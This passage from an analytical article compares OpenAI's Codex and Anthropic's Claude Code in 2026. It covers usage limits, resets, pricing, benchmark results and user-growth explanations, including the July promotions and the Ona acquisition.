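Raising the limit by half has the same effect on this developer as cutting the price by a third. A colleague who needs only 40 fixes a month pays 50 cents for each with or without the higher limit. Generous limits therefore appeal to the heaviest users, who are also the most expensive to serve. A free reset is worth most to someone who has just run out and almost nothing to someone whose week has just begun.

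OpenAI similarly sells its plans by how much usage they allow. In May, OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* listed a $100 plan with five times the limits of the $20 Plus plan, so both plans cost the same per unit of usage. Until the end of that month, OpenAI doubled the allowance on the $100 plan, which halved its unit price. Subscribers who run out can buy credits or an immediate reset, according to OpenAI's *How resets work in Codex*.

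A five-hour limit restricts how much of the weekly allowance someone can use in one sitting, which spreads demand over the day and lets the company run fewer servers. Lifting it helps a developer with a deadline but doesn't increase the weekly allowance. Vaughan (2026), in *The Shared Agentic Credit Pool*, points out that Codex still drew on the same pool as ChatGPT Work and several other products, so an afternoon spent on spreadsheets left less for programming.

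Usage limits can lead Codex users to switch to Claude Code. In *Has the 5-hour usage session been removed from Codex CLI?*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum, a Plus subscriber describes using up the week's allowance in one session and then having to wait six days. The subscriber preferred Codex but kept switching to Claude Code to meet deadlines. This is one complaint, but anyone with both subscriptions and a deadline would probably do the same.

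### The July contest

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, together with ChatGPT Work and the merged desktop app. Over the next 48 hours, traffic reached about twice its previous peak, according to 董.

On 12 July, Sottiaux announced that the two agents had 6 million users and that OpenAI was temporarily lifting the five-hour limit on its Plus, Business and Pro plans. He also promised a reset and said that the main version of the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would use less of people's allowances. Android Authority (2026) put that gain at 10%. OpenAI also let people use resets they had saved, called banked resets, on the web and in the mobile app. For the first two hours, a bug made some of these resets fail. OpenAI could not tell exactly whose had failed, so it gave a new one to everyone who had tried to use one in that time, about 500,000 users, according to PC Watch.

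OpenAI was giving away more usage while its servers were overloaded, so it cut back elsewhere. It shrank the context window from 372,000 tokens to 272,000, saying that the larger one had caused unexpected billing problems. In a job that adds 1,000 tokens at each step, Codex would have to compact the conversation after at most 272 steps instead of 372. The few users with very large jobs therefore got slightly less for their money. OpenAI also reduced how often GPT-5.6 started too many agents at the highest reasoning setting. 董 reports that some users saw the smaller window as a hidden downgrade, while others appreciated that Sottiaux had explained it.

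On 12 July, Anthropic announced that it was extending both subscribers' access to Fable 5 and Claude Code's 50% higher weekly limits until 19 July. During the promotion, people on any paid plan could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5. Anthropic had planned to end this access and charge separately for the model because it was unsure that it had enough capacity.

董 presents Anthropic's July announcement as a response to OpenAI's 7 million milestone and describes the higher limits as new. Both details seem to be wrong. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* dates the increase from 13 May, so the July announcement only extended it, and Anthropic later extended it again to 31 August. Willison (2026) quoted the announcement on 12 July, when OpenAI was still celebrating 6 million, and the 7 million milestone came about a day later. Anthropic may well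 have been responding to GPT-5.6 instead.

Anthropic had already postponed removing Fable 5 from its plans, and Willison thought OpenAI was winning users simply because nobody knew how long the model would stay. That is plausible, since a developer choosing a $100 subscription on 12 July would want to know which model it would include on 20 July.

Anthropic gave way within a week and, from 20 July, made Fable 5 a permanent part of its Max and Team Premium plans, still for up to half of the weekly allowance. Subscribers to the cheaper plans had to pay for Fable 5 by usage and received a one-time $100 credit. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, Willison (2026) attributes the decision to GPT-5.6 Sol and, perhaps to a lesser extent, the Chinese model Kimi 3. The announcement he quotes gives no reason, but the timing makes competition a likely one. OpenAI still had the better offer at $20 a month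 for users who wanted their provider's strongest coding model, because Plus included GPT-5.6 Sol.

The two models scored almost the same that month on a harder test, the 74-task Terminal-Bench 3.0. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex solved 34.4% of the tasks, and Fable 5 in Claude Code solved 33.8%. Sol cost about 40% less to run, and cost was the clearer difference, as it had been in February.

### Which July change mattered most?

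The looser limits can't explain the first jump in July, because OpenAI lifted the five-hour limit only after the count had reached 6 million. They may have helped with the next few million, but someone who has never opened Codex has never run into its limits, so limits mainly affect how much existing users do and whether they stay. The merged app best explains most of the growth in the combined count, because it put an agent in front of people who already used ChatGPT, including many who would never have installed a programming tool.

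Events from late July onward support this. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, and it scored 42.7% on Terminal-Bench 3.0, eight points more than GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 also led an August test by the team behind the web framework Ruby on Rails, succeeding in 58 of 63 runs, one more than Fable 5 (Ruby on Rails, 2026). Yet OpenAI's combined user count doubled to 20 million between 21 July and late August, so most of the new users were evidently not comparing coding test results.

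OpenAI restored the five-hour limit for Plus subscribers on 25 August, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI restores 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus users*. The user count still reached 35 million by the end of September, so the gains didn't depend on the missing limit either.

Programmers who already used Claude Code had good reasons to try Codex, which offered a cheaper model of similar quality and a more generous allowance. Claude Code's estimated revenue hardly grew in July, which may be partly because programmers were giving Codex some of their work. Claude Code may also have been running out of new users who were easy to win over, as 虎嗅网 argued. The revenue estimates cannot distinguish between these explanations.

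### From GPT-6 to Fable 5.2

In September, the companies released new models every week or two. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* tested them on 66 tasks, with each company's models in its own agent and at the maximum effort setting.

| Model and agent | Released | Tasks solved | Cost of the full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 22 September | 64.8% ± 3.1 | $4,700 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 3 September | 58.2% ± 2.8 | $3,300 |
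| GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex | 29 September | 58.2% ± 3.1 | $600 |
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 1 September | 57.9% ± 3.8 | $6,200 |
| Fable 5 in Claude Code | 9 June | 44.5% ± 3.8 | $7,300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 26 June | 37.3% ± 3.8 | $2,500 |

Claude Code with Opus 5.5 solved the most tasks, but it cost about seven times as much per solved task as Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol. A company might gladly pay that for a difficult migration. For updating one library in 400 repositories, it would make more sense to try the cheaper model first.

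Fable 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by seven points in the table, although the two were tied on version 3.0 in July. Version 4.0 dropped eight of the earlier tasks and revised 20, so flaws in those tasks may have hidden a real difference. Developers in July would have seen two apparently equal models at different prices.

Other tests from the autumn favour different companies. GPT-6 Astra leads Snorkel AI's Agentic Coding 2.0 with 47.6%, while Opus 5.5 leads it by 39.3% to 36.8% on Senior SWE-bench, which covers the kind of work a senior engineer does. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports 87.64% for Opus 5.5 and 87.27% for GPT-6 Astra on that older test, with both models in Terminus 2. By then the test was too easy to separate them, and Vals AI stopped running it on new models.

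Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in the autumn. It charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, which Amplifying calculates is 20% less than it charged for Fable 5.1. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second for general ability on 17 November. The firm scores coding agents separately, by averaging their results on tests of code changes, terminal work and questions about a repository (Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*).

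Anthropic has kept the July compromise for its strongest models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, Max and Ultra subscribers can use up to half of their weekly allowance on any Fable model, while Pro subscribers pay extra. Fable 5.2 came with some additional free use for a limited time.

OpenAI has not published a count of agent users since September, so it is impossible to say whether any of the November releases moved users between Codex and Claude Code.

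### Could Ona explain any of the growth?

Ona's technology cannot have caused the July growth. The combined count passed 10 million by 21 July, 20 days before the deal closed, when the two companies were still independent. The June announcement may have made some large companies more interested in Codex, but a bank would be very unlikely to approve a new coding agent in under six weeks, and even a large bank has only a few thousand programmers.

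The acquisition is also an unlikely cause of the later increases. OpenAI reached 20 million users about 11 days after the deal closed. It announced 35 million users on 29 September, the same day it launched the new Codex Cloud, so the ability to close a laptop while Codex kept working came too late to affect that figure.

Ona would barely change user counts even if the acquisition were a great success. A bank with 4,000 programmers would add about 0.01% to a total of 35 million users. A hundred such banks would add just over 1%, less than ChatGPT Work might gain in a good week. Their contracts could still be worth a lot to OpenAI.

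Ona could still be the reason companies signed contracts after the closing, particularly since Codex became available in customers' own cloud accounts. The most direct evidence would be the number of companies using Ona to run Codex in their own accounts, and how many of them had previously refused to use it on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI would have to exclude Ona's old customers, some of whom moved from Claude to Codex only because Anthropic cut off Ona's access. It would also have to separate new customers from those OpenAI and Ona already shared.

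Outsiders could look for Ona's effect by comparing industries. Better models and lower prices should make Codex more attractive to both banks and games studios, but Ona should matter mainly to banks. If Codex's share of coding work grew faster at banks and drug companies than at similar-sized companies with fewer restrictions, Ona would be a plausible reason. The comparison should use Codex's share rather than its total use, because Anthropic has offered self-hosted Claude Code environments since August and may be attracting the same cautious customers. Nobody has published such figures. A bank's account of why it chose Codex would also help, especially if the bank had first tried Claude Code in its own cloud.
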